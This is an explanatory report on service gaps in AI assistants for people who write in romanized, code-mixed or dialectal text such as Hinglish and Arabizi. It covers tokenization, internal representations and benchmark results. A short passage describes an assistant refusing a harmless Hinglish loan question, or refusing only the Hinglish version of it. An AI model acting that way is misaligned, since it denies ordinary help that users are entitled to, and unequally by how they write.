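# Service gaps for people who write to AI assistants in romanized, code-mixed or nonstandard text

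## What romanized and code-mixed writing is, and what counts as a service gap

Romanized writing uses Latin letters for a language usually written in another script. A Hindi speaker asking "how are you?" may type *aap kaise hain* instead of आप कैसे हैं, and an Arabic speaker may type *mar7aba* ("hello") instead of مرحبا. According to *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of how well language models generate romanized text in Indian languages, hundreds of millions of people write this way when they use digital services, which now include AI assistants. Many of them also mix in English words, shorten words, or write in a dialect that schools don't teach.

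An assistant can serve such writers worse than others by giving less accurate answers, misunderstanding what they want, declining harmless requests, or replying in a language or script they did not choose. Each is a separate kind of gap, and the usual tests of multilingual models provide little evidence about any of them. XQuAD, MLQA and IndicQA, three question-answering benchmarks that *The Invisible Gap* lists, contain no romanized text. They measure performance in a language's native script, meaning its official script, such as Devanagari for Hindi. A good score on them is only indirect evidence of how well a model handles romanized Hindi.

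### Romanization, code-mixing, dialect and misspelling

Here is one short request in four forms.

| Form | Request |
|---|---|
| English | What do I have to do for this loan? |
| Hindi in Devanagari | इस कर्ज़ के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? |
| Romanized Hindi | Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| Hinglish | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |

The Devanagari and romanized versions differ only in script. Their words, grammar and register (the variety and level of formality of a text) are the same, and the romanized line is no closer to English than the Devanagari one.

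In the Hinglish version, the English word *loan* has replaced the Hindi *karz*. This is code-mixing, the use of two languages within one sentence or message. Hinglish is the everyday name for Hindi mixed with English, usually written in Latin letters. *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text* (Das and Gambäck, 2014) reserves "code-mixing" for changes of language inside a sentence and uses "code-switching" as the more general term. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, uses "code-switching" for all such mixing.

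Code-mixed text does not have to use Latin letters. A Hindi writer can spell the English word "loan" in Devanagari, as लोन, and the sentence is still code-mixed. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of more than 1.3 million generated conversations, has code-mixed text in nine Indian languages, each in both native and romanized script. However, annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) observed that people who mix Hindi and English informally mostly use the Latin script.

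Dialect is a separate category. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, define a dialect, like a language, by its grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. All three can show in writing. For example, some writers of African American English type *talmbout* for "talking about" because they pronounce it that way. Accidental misspellings and typing shortcuts such as *gr8* for "great" have nothing to do with where the writer comes from. The Hinglish request above does have a dialect feature, the colloquial *yeh* before *loan ke liye*, where taught Hindi requires *is*.

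Romanized Hindi and Arabic usually have no fixed spelling, which makes it harder to distinguish dialect from misspelling. Romanization can even make a dialect easier to see. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) asked Arabic speakers to spell the word رقيق in Latin characters. Most Moroccans wrote *r9i9* and most Lebanese wrote *r2i2*, matching their different pronunciations of the letter ق.

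Real messages tend to combine several of these features. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question about pregnancy sent to an Indian health service: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", roughly "what should one do and not do in the eighth month". The sender used Latin letters, one English word, dropped vowels (*krna* for *karna*) and a clipped spoken form (*ni* for *nahin*, "not"). If an assistant handles this message badly, researchers can't tell from that failure alone which feature caused it. They therefore write paired prompts, the same request in two or more forms, and compare the replies.

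### Measuring how mixed a text is

Das and Gambäck also introduced the most common measure of mixing, the code-mixing index. An annotator first labels every word with its language. Names, abbreviations, emoticons and other items that belong to no particular language drop out. The index is then one minus the share of the dominant language among the words that remain:

CMI = 1 − max(w) / (n − u)

Here n is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in the text, u is the number that belong to no particular language, and max(w) is the number of words in the dominant language. A text scores 0 if it is in one language or has no language-labeled words. Das and Gambäck multiply the result by 100, but many find the plain fraction easier to read.

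"Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega" has eight words, seven Hindi and one English, so its index is 1 − 7/8 = 0.125. One word can change the index of a short text considerably, as two questions in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) show. The romanized question "Bharat ki rajdhani kya hai?" ("What is the capital of India?") scores 0. With *capital* in place of *rajdhani* it scores 0.25, because the calculation excludes the name *Bharat* and one of the four remaining words is English. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give Indian users, includes a more heavily mixed question about the size of pay rise to expect, "Mujhe apni upcoming appraisal mein kitne percentage salary hike expect karna chahiye?" Six of its twelve words are English, so its index is 0.5. This is the highest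 possible for two languages, since the dominant one always supplies at least half the words.

Das and Gambäck collected an English-Bengali corpus from campus Facebook groups. About 21% of its utterances contained mixing, and those averaged 0.245, so the loan request is lightly mixed by comparison.

The index has some weaknesses. It depends on how each word is labeled, and Das and Gambäck acknowledge that the border between a borrowed word and a foreign one is not always clear. If an annotator labels *loan* as Hindi, the loan request scores 0. Word order also doesn't affect the score, so five Hindi words followed by five English ones score the same as ten words that alternate. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) reports that Gambäck and Das revised the formula in 2016 to include switch points, the places where a word follows one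 in another language. The loan request has two, one going into English and one going back to Hindi. Neither version takes script into account, so the index alone doesn't show whether the text was romanized.

### Who writes this way, and why

Sheth and colleagues estimate that more than 4.5 billion people could mix languages, based on figures that 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual. They take these figures partly from Preply, a language-tutoring company, and the total is at best an upper limit because many bilingual people never mix languages in writing.

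Hindi speakers seem to mix languages in ordinary speech and to do the same when they type. *What is India speaking* (2014) reports interviews with 24 north Indians who had learned Hindi at home and also spoke English. They were told to answer only in Hindi, but between 12% and 13% of the words in their answers were English, about the same proportion as in the loan request. Earlier studies report motives for switching that differ from place to place. In one study of Facebook users that Das and Gambäck review, 45% of switches met a real need for a word and 40% were made to talk about a particular topic. Other work on text messages, chats and emails found that people switched mainly to show that they belonged to a group.

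These reasons for mixing do not explain the choice of script. The best evidence on that choice comes from Keleg and colleagues, who surveyed 189 Arabic speakers about Arabizi between June and August 2025. Arabizi is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits, with digits such as 3 (for ع) and 7 (for ح) standing for sounds that English lacks. It spread because early phones did not properly support the Arabic script. People still use Arabizi even though Arabic keyboards are now widely available.

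Convenience was the most frequent theme among the 91 respondents who explained their views. Thirteen said Arabizi is faster to type, and eleven said it saves them from switching keyboards when they mix languages. Eight found it useful only when they had no Arabic keyboard. Another eight mentioned its use for people who cannot read Arabic script, such as some Arabs who live abroad. Some respondents, however, feared a loss of proficiency and cultural identity, or saw no need for Arabizi now that Arabic keyboards are widely available.

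In Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, respondents split between finding Arabizi useful only in limited contexts and preferring it to the Arabic script. Most Algerians (13 of 21) and Egyptians (22 of 33) found it useful only in limited contexts, but ten Egyptians had given it up altogether, compared with one or none in each of the other four countries. Across all five countries, more respondents said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they began texting than said it had grown.

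Keleg and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found Arabizi in wide use among Egyptians aged 17 to 23, so their own results do not show that it has died out, even in Egypt. They recruited through social media, personal networks and research mailing lists, so students and researchers are probably overrepresented, and they state that the sample does not represent any country's population. The survey also does not establish how often people write to AI assistants in Arabizi, which they name as a subject for future work.

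Khullar and colleagues tested how reliably language models identify emergencies in each script, using WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers sent to a maternal-health organization in India. They report that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized. Their table shows 702 of 860 for Hindi, which is closer to 82%, and 383 of 523 for Telugu, which matches the reported 73%. Shares calculated from the same table are 64% for Punjabi, 45% for Kannada, 41% for Nepali and 39% for Marathi.

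These shares are a less certain guide to Indian users at large. Khullar and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations, stratifying the sample to cover every language and a range of message lengths. An average across languages would therefore be meaningless, and even the share within one language may be somewhat off if romanized messages tend to be shorter or longer than others. The figures also count messages rather than people, and come from a single organization. Still, sampling is unlikely to explain a majority of four in five, which suggests that tests in Devanagari alone would miss most of what this service's Hindi-speaking users typed.

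### Quality-of-service harm

The idea that unequal performance is a harm in its own right comes from fairness research. Sarah Bird and three co-authors set it out in Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper on a software toolkit for assessing fairness. Their example is a facial recognition system that does not consistently recognize people with particular skin tones. They distinguish this from unfair allocation, as when a screening tool withholds jobs from women, and from stereotyping, as when a translation system turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "She is a nurse". *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the toolkit's documentation, defines harm by its impact on people, not by its cause or anyone's intent. On this view, misreading Hinglish is a harm whether an assistant's developers neglected it or could not find enough data.

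*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides quality-of-service harm, a term it credits to Bird and colleagues, into alienation, increased labor and loss of the service's benefits. In speech recognition research that the taxonomy cites, error rates were 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and people changed how they spoke to get a usable result. Someone who retypes a Hinglish question in English before the assistant understands it does the same kind of extra work, but a test that scores only the last answer would record no harm.

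Microsoft (2022) requires its teams to provide equal quality of service under Goal F1 of its Responsible AI Standard. A team must identify the demographic groups at risk of worse service, set a maximum performance difference between groups for each metric, evaluate the system against that limit, and tell customers about disparities that may still exceed it. Allocation and stereotyping fall under separate goals.

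Romanized writers fit this scheme imperfectly. Microsoft's standard concerns demographic groups, and its recommended tools cover age, gender identity and ancestry, but the same person may write in both Devanagari and Hinglish, so it is more exact to compare messages. A service gap is a difference in the quality of help people get for the same request because of how they write it. The script gap is the part of that difference that appears when the script changes but the language and content do not. Whether a gap between messages amounts to a harm to a group depends on who writes in the affected form and whether they have an alternative. For example, an Arabic speaker who cannot read the Arabic script has no alternative except to write in another language.

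Harvey and colleagues applied the concept to chatbots, reasoning that people usually use a chatbot to get something done. Their approach differs from earlier work on dialect, in which researchers showed models tweets in African American English and asked them to assign the writers adjectives, jobs or criminal sentences. Those tests measure stereotyping. A model could pass them and still misunderstand a loan request, or it could answer the request perfectly while stereotyping the writer.

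Not every refusal is a service gap either. *OffTopicEval* (2025) contains sample rules for a loan assistant that let it outline the application steps but forbid it to calculate a customer's personal interest rate. An assistant that follows these rules will decline to calculate the rate whether the customer asks in English or in Hinglish, so both customers get the same service. The loan request in the table falls within the rules if it concerns how to apply. Declining it would then be over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, and declining only the Hinglish version would also be a service gap.

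### How an assistant is trained

An assistant starts as a language model, which learns in pretraining to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. Next, in preference training, people compare possible replies, a second model called the reward model learns to score replies as those people would, and developers adjust the assistant toward higher scores. In safety training, which often overlaps with preference training, the assistant learns from examples which requests to decline and which to answer. Developers also filter harmful material out of the pretraining text. Harvey and colleagues point to evidence that such filters disproportionately remove text by or about minority groups, which can leave a model less able to understand their dialects. It is a separate question whether filters treat romanized text the same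 way. Because the stages use different data, the pretraining text could include a lot of Hinglish while the examples that teach the model what to refuse include almost none.

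## How a language model reads romanized and mixed text

A language model works on tokens rather than individual letters. A tokenizer cuts the message into these tokens, and the model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors using the surrounding text to predict what comes next. Romanized writing can cause trouble even before tokenization, because people spell the same word in many ways.

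### Spelling

Keleg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 69 spellings of *inshallah* ("God willing") in one collection of Algerian comments. Spelling also varies in romanized Indian languages. In *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages*, Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues list twelve spellings, ignoring capitalization, of the Hindi word भारतीय ("Indian"), including *bharatiya*, *bhartiy* and *bhrtiya*.

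A model learns what a word means from the contexts in which the word occurs, so each extra spelling leaves less evidence for the others. Suppose a word occurs 900 times in a model's Devanagari training text and 900 times in its romanized text, where it has three equally common spellings. Each romanized spelling then occurs only 300 times. A phrase of two such words can be spelled nine ways, and a sentence of ten can be spelled 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. The bigger loss is probably in short phrases, which would otherwise recur often enough for a model to learn them whole, whereas most ten-word sentences are new to a model in any script.

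The calculation also wrongly assumes that writers choose spellings at random. In the Algerian comments, *ch* was about ten times as common as *sh* for the same sound. Consonants generally vary less than vowels. For example, *habibi* ("my love") is spelled *7abibi*, *7abebe*, *7bibi* and *7bbi*, all with the 7. Keleg and colleagues found similar regularity within each of the five dialects they studied. Kumar and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the net effect. Their Hindi sentences contain about 26,300 different words in Devanagari and 41,600 in Latin letters, an increase of 58%. For Gujarati the increase is only 6%. Some of the increase may come from capital letters, which Indian scripts lack.

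Romanization also makes different words look the same. *Matar* can mean "airport" (مطار) or "rain" (مطر) in several Arabic dialects. In Hindi, *sir* may be the English title or the Hindi word for "head", and *kar* may be "do" or "car". Context usually shows which word is meant. "Mere sir me dard hai" is about a headache, and "Main sir se milne ja rha" is about going to meet someone. A model can use context too, though a very short message provides less of it. When Kumar and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to convert whole Hindi sentences back to Devanagari, its word error rate was 0.31, compared with 0.48 for a converter that handles each word separately. Llama is also much larger than the converter, so context may not explain the whole difference.

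### Tokens and fertility

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often 100,000 tokens or more. Common English words become single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several. The Hindi verb *karna* ("to do") and its shortened form *krna* may therefore reach the model as quite different token sequences.

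The usual measure of this fragmentation is fertility. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), a report on adapting a model to eight Indian languages, defines it as

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

where spaces mark the boundaries between words. A fertility of 1 means one token per word. Higher fertility costs money, because companies charge developers by the token. It also slows replies, which a model produces one token at a time, and it reduces how much text fits in the context window, the maximum that a model can take in at once.

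*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared public tokenizers on 10,000 Hindi strings from Wikipedia that native speakers had romanized by hand and on 13,732 romanized Hinglish social media posts with English translations.

| Tokenizer | Romanized Hindi tokens for each Devanagari token | Tokens per word, Hinglish posts | Tokens per word, English translations |
|---|---|---|---|
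| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 1.77 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.23 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.76 | 2.24 | 1.63 |

GPT-4's tokenizer splits Devanagari into roughly one token per character, so writing Hindi in Latin letters cuts the count by 60%. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI has also used for later models, needs far fewer tokens for Devanagari, and romanized Hindi now takes 8% more tokens than the native script. Romanized writers are no worse off than before, because the Hinglish count also fell. Sarvam-1, which the Indian company Sarvam AI built for Indian languages, uses the most tokens of the four for Hinglish. At these average rates, the eight-word loan request from the previous section would take about 13 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 18 with Sarvam-1's.

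Arimbur and colleagues also estimate that a customer-support bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English, about 72,600 in Hinglish and 89,145 in Devanagari Hindi. Hinglish costs less than Devanagari partly because it contains English words, although romanized Hindi alone needs slightly more tokens than Devanagari. The comparison is rough because the Hinglish token rate comes from social media posts and the Hindi rate from professionally translated sentences.

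Including romanized text when building a tokenizer does not necessarily solve the problem. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion* describes a tokenizer built this way that still used, on average, 1.84 times as many tokens per word for romanized text as for native script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the same average, with 1.65 tokens per word for Hindi in Devanagari and 2.73 for romanized Hindi. For Tamil, the count rises from 2.31 to 5.96. Both reports used samples romanized by machine with ITRANS, a scheme that produces spellings few people would type, so the ratio for real messages could be quite different.

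High fertility does not prove that a model understands less. Arimbur and colleagues did not test answers, and they cite evidence that fewer tokens do not by themselves make a better model. Perplexity comes closer to measuring comprehension. It expresses how badly a model predicts the next token as a number of equally likely options. *Script Sensitivity* (2026) reports perplexities for 24 open models on Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, and many exceed 1,000 on romanized text. Pythia-410M, a small model, has a perplexity of 2.58 on native script and 1,245 on romanized text.

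That contrast is misleading because, as *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) points out, the figures are per token. A tokenizer with poor coverage of Sinhala script splits each character into several bytes, and once a model has the first byte, the others are easy to guess. With GPT-4's tokenizer, native-script Sinhala takes four times as many tokens as romanized Sinhala. If Pythia's ratio were similar, a romanized word of three tokens would carry about 31 bits of uncertainty (3 × log₂ 1,245), and the same word in native script would carry about 16 (12 × log₂ 2.58). The romanized word would still be harder to predict, but by a factor of almost two rather than 480.

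### Whether the model represents both scripts alike

After the text is tokenized, a model could in principle connect a romanized word to the same concept as the native-script word. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RomanLens* using activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another and see how the output changes.

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One prompt asked it to translate a Hindi word into Italian, such as the word for "elephant", and another asked it to translate a different word from Malayalam into Italian, such as the word for "sun". The researchers took the vectors at the end of the Hindi word, from a chosen layer onward, and put them in the corresponding place in the Malayalam prompt. If the model then produced the Italian for "elephant", the vectors must have carried that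 concept. They ran the test with the Hindi word in Devanagari and again in Latin letters. The probability of the transplanted concept, plotted layer by layer, was almost the same in both cases, with a divergence between the two curves below 0.01, where 0 means identical. Averaging over several Indian languages gave the same result.

This is good evidence that a model can reach the same concept from either script. But the test used single, simple words, and each romanized word had one spelling, produced by a program and checked by a person. Each prompt also included five worked examples. A real message with dropped vowels and clipped words, such as the pregnancy question in the previous section, is considerably harder.

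Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, got a result that seems to point the other way. They searched for units that respond mainly to particular languages. A unit here is either a single neuron or a feature, meaning a pattern of activity that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder has picked out. For each unit they estimated how often it was active in each language and calculated the entropy of the distribution:

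H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is language i's share of the unit's activity. A unit that responds only to Hindi has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to every language has the highest possible entropy. They kept units with low entropy.

They made this selection separately for native-script sentences and for machine-romanized versions of them. They measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set had 100 units and 40 were in both, the index would be 40/160, or 0.25.

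For Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, the overlap index was typically below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and close to zero between romanized text and English. Romanized Hindi overlapped little with English despite sharing its alphabet. The average overlap between scripts was about 0.11 in this model and 0.25 in the larger Llama-3-8B. By comparison, shuffling the words of each sentence left an overlap of about 0.60.

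Verma and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless understand romanized text, because they can translate it into English. The translation scores, which compare each translation with a human reference, support this claim much more strongly for some languages than for others.

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
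| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

These models still translate well from romanized Russian, so comprehension can be good even when overlap is low. Romanized Hindi is only partly intelligible to them, and romanized Urdu is barely intelligible. Weak comprehension may partly explain the low overlap for those two languages.

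The two studies are compatible, since a romanized word could activate its own script-specific units and still lead to the same concept as the word in its native script. Verma and colleagues deliberately selected units that distinguish between languages, which excludes the units most likely to represent a shared meaning, those active across many languages. Saji and colleagues copied whole vectors and checked only whether the meaning survived. The choice of model probably does not explain the difference, since both teams tested versions of Gemma 2 9B.

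Work on Serbian supports this reading. Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, counted all active features, including those not specific to a language. The features active for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.65 in the largest.

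A later and larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), found an average of 0.73 for one large model. Changing the script altered the active features less than rewording an English sentence did. Karne also objects that Verma and colleagues changed two things at once, because machine-romanized text is both unnatural and in another script. The criticism is fair for their samples, some of which had diacritics that nobody types, but it does not apply to romanized Hindi in general. Serbian is only an analogy, since both of its scripts have standard spelling and plenty of published text.

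The script-specific units seem to strongly influence what the model writes. When Verma and colleagues took the units that responded to Devanagari but not to romanized Hindi and set their activity to its average on English text, Llama-3.2-1B often switched from Hindi to fluent English. Doing the same to units that responded to both scripts had little effect.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found something similar for Hindi and Arabic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the native and romanized versions of a sentence become easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers, where the model prepares its output. The researchers then took the activity of five attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) from native-script runs and copied it into romanized ones. When they kept the copied activity in place throughout, every reply switched from Latin letters to Devanagari.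 Much of the separation between scripts may therefore concern the form of the reply rather than the meaning of the message.

### Mixed sentences

*Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences that mix two languages, which none of the previous experiments did. It used 21,139 sentences in English, Devanagari Hindi and romanized Hinglish to test encoders, models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as classification but do not write replies. Given an English sentence, the encoder had to pick its counterpart from eleven candidates. mBERT, a widely used encoder, succeeded 72.3% of the time when the candidates were in Hindi and 55.7% when they were in Hinglish. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. Matches between Hindi and Hinglish were the weakest.

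The encoders also gave more weight to the English words in a Hinglish sentence than to the Hindi ones. This could matter a good deal for requests. In "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega", only the topic, *loan*, is in English, and the question itself is in Hindi. A model that gave too much weight to *loan* might explain what a loan is when the writer wants to know how to get one.

Further training mBERT on romanized Hinglish brought Hinglish closer to English but pushed English and Devanagari Hindi apart. Training that also included Devanagari text improved the match between Hindi and Hinglish. It is unclear how much of the original weakness came from mixing languages, because the Hinglish and Hindi sentences also used different scripts. Most of the Hindi was also machine-translated. mBERT is much older and smaller than the models behind current assistants, so the pattern is more informative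 than the exact scores.

### Whether Latin letters are the problem

A model might do badly on romanized text because Latin letters lose information that the native script preserves. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) tested this in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* by pretraining small encoders from scratch in six languages. For each language, one encoder learned from documents in their original script and others learned from romanized copies of the same documents, with the same computing budget. One romanization program, URoman, uses only basic Latin letters, while the other, UConv, follows standard schemes and uses accents and other marks to keep distinctions. The researchers then trained every encoder on five tasks, including classifying a text's topic and recognizing names.

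| Training text | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 81.0 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| URoman | 80.7 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 78.4 |
| UConv | 80.9 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 79.2 |

The average loss was 1.3% with URoman and 0.5% with UConv. Most of it came from Chinese and Japanese, whose characters carry information that romanization discards. Hindi and Arabic lost almost nothing. A multilingual encoder showed the same general pattern, and sharing one alphabet did not cause the languages to interfere with each other.

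So Latin letters alone are not much of an obstacle for Hindi or Arabic, at least in tasks like these. But the experiment removed two difficulties of real romanized text. The encoders were trained on as much romanized text as the others were on native script, whereas an ordinary model is probably trained on far less. Each program also spells a given word the same way every time, while people's spelling varies. The programs did preserve ambiguity, since different native-script words can still end up with the same Latin form. The results therefore suggest that context resolves most of the ambiguity, and that scarce training text and varied spelling are the likelier causes of trouble. Training another encoder on the same documents in the varied spellings people use would help separate these two causes, but Ebing and colleagues did not do this.

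### What to expect from assistants

If scarce training text is a major cause, the script gap should be larger for languages with less romanized text online. Verma and colleagues' translation scores fit this prediction. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, and the same program romanized both, but on Llama-3-8B Hindi's score fell by 0.30 and Marathi's by 0.43. Hindi very likely has more romanized text on the internet, though the study did not measure how much of it was in the models' training data. Urdu's drop of 0.49 is harder to interpret because its script usually omits short vowels. A program that converts letter by letter cannot restore them, so the romanized version may have been unusually hard to read.

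The gap should also shrink as models improve. Romanized Hindi scored 0.14 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.42 on the 8B model and 0.53 on Gemma-2-9B. All three models are small by current standards, so the languages' ranking is a better guide to today's assistants than the size of the losses.

An assistant may also understand a romanized message but act on it poorly. Safety training may include little romanized text. If what an assistant learns from that training depends partly on script-specific activity, it may not carry over fully to the same message in Latin letters. Verma and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for earlier findings that a change of language or script can alter safety-related replies, but they did not test it.

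Karne's work on feature labels shows how such a failure could happen. Karne examined features that appeared to track a topic in both English and Russian. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in a reworded English sentence, a figure Karne treats as an upper bound. They also missed Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian, although the words were identical. A model can therefore process two versions of a sentence in much the same way overall and still lose a particular feature in one of them. If an assistant relied on that feature to recognize an emergency, it might translate a message correctly and still fail to treat it as urgent. A translation test would miss this problem, so researchers also need to check how the assistant responds to the message.

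## Accuracy on Hinglish and Arabizi tasks

The first shared benchmarks for code-mixed text, GLUECoS and LinCE, appeared in 2020, before chat assistants came into wide use. In most of their tasks, a system labeled words, for example by language or part of speech, or classified a text as positive or negative. Sheth and colleagues list these tasks among the field's standard problems before large language models. But a system could label every word of "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega" correctly and still be unable to answer the question.

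### Indi-RomCoM

Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, came closer to testing what assistants do. (This is not the Das who helped devise the code-mixing index.) They began with 700 English items, 100 for each of seven tasks: solving grade-school math problems, completing word analogies, breaking a question into smaller ones, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating product reviews, and recognizing toxic text. They then mixed each item with one of four languages (Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil) at three levels, which they labeled 25%, 50% and 75%, and repeated this for every language, producing 8,400 test items.

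Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mixed the languages by replacing words in the English sentences with words from Indian languages. At the lowest level it replaced only terms specific to the task, such as *quality* in a product review. At the middle level it also replaced connectives such as *but* and concrete nouns such as *police*, and at the highest level it also replaced function words and whole clauses. Conversion programs then put the Indian words into Latin letters.

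Das and colleagues tested 19 models. These are the average accuracies of nine of them, in percent.

| Model | English | 25% level | 50% level | 75% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 46.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
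| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| TamilLLaMA-7B | 26.9 | 28.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at every level of mixing, but its score fell 7.5 points at the heaviest level, or about one more wrong answer in every 13 questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell 7.3 points, and Sarvam-30B fell 8.1 even though Sarvam AI trained it for Indian languages. Mistral-3B, a small model, lost almost half of its correct answers.

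Accuracy on the mixed items was highest in math, where Llama-3.1-70B reached about 80%, and lowest in word analogies and toxicity. Das and colleagues conclude that mixing harms reasoning tasks less than detection tasks. Their breakdown by task doesn't support this well because it leaves out the English scores, so a low score may only mean that the task is hard in any language. The tasks also differ in how much mixing they contain. At the heaviest level, 15% of English words were replaced in math and 9% in product reviews, but 98% in toxicity. Models may have done well on math and reviews mainly because those items were still close to plain English.

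Models were most accurate on Hindi and least accurate on Gujarati, with Bengali and Tamil in between. Das and colleagues attribute this to how much of each language the models saw in training, which fits the prediction in the previous section that scarce text widens the gap. The Hindi result is more convincing evidence for this than the Gujarati result, because the Hindi items kept less of their English wording than the Bengali and Tamil ones and models still did better on them. The Gujarati items kept the least English of all, so some of their difficulty may come from having more English words replaced.

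### What the loss consists of

The baseline is English, and no condition uses native scripts for the Indian words. The losses therefore combine the effect of another language with that of Latin letters, so a script gap can't be calculated from them.

The items are also much less mixed than the names of the levels suggest. Das and colleagues measure mixing with what they call the code-mixing index, which they calculate as the share of replaceable English words that were replaced. It can therefore exceed 0.5, the ceiling for two languages under the formula given earlier. They aimed for an index between 0.60 and 0.85 at the top level but measured an average of 0.36, compared with 0.29 at the middle level and 0.25 at the lowest. The toxicity task raises the average, which for the other six tasks runs from about 0.13 at the lowest level to 0.24 at the highest.

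In the paper's samples, a Tamil product review at the 50% level reads "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot", in which *marrum* ("and") is the only Tamil word. The sample math problem for Hindi at the same level is entirely in English, and only its worked solution mixes languages. According to the paper's appendix, toxic inputs were never mixed, but the sample toxic input is in Hinglish. If the appendix is right, the low toxicity scores cannot support Das and colleagues' claim that models miss harm expressed in mixed text.

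The romanized text that does exist doesn't always resemble what people type. One Tamil sample contains *jharibharghghaghghudhiya*, a machine spelling of the word for "verifiable". A Tamil speaker would probably write something closer to *saripaarkkakkoodiya*.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 7.5 points in total, with 5.3 lost at the lightest level of mixing and only 2.2 more between there and the heaviest, although Das and colleagues describe the decline as severe and steadily increasing with the amount of mixing. Four models improved slightly at one of the heavier levels. Something other than the number of Indian words may explain much of the first drop. Every prompt included an instruction to respond in the same language and script as the input, so a mixed item also required a mixed reply. Some of the lost points may reflect difficulty in writing mixed text rather than in understanding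 it. In the classification tasks, an answer also counted only if it matched the expected label exactly.

Scoring problems could also explain why three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and TamilLLaMA-7B, did better on mixed text than on English at every level. Qwen3-14B scored 29.5% in English, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model about a tenth of its size, scored 43.4%. Scoring that missed many of Qwen3-14B's English answers is a more likely explanation than the model being better at Hinglish.

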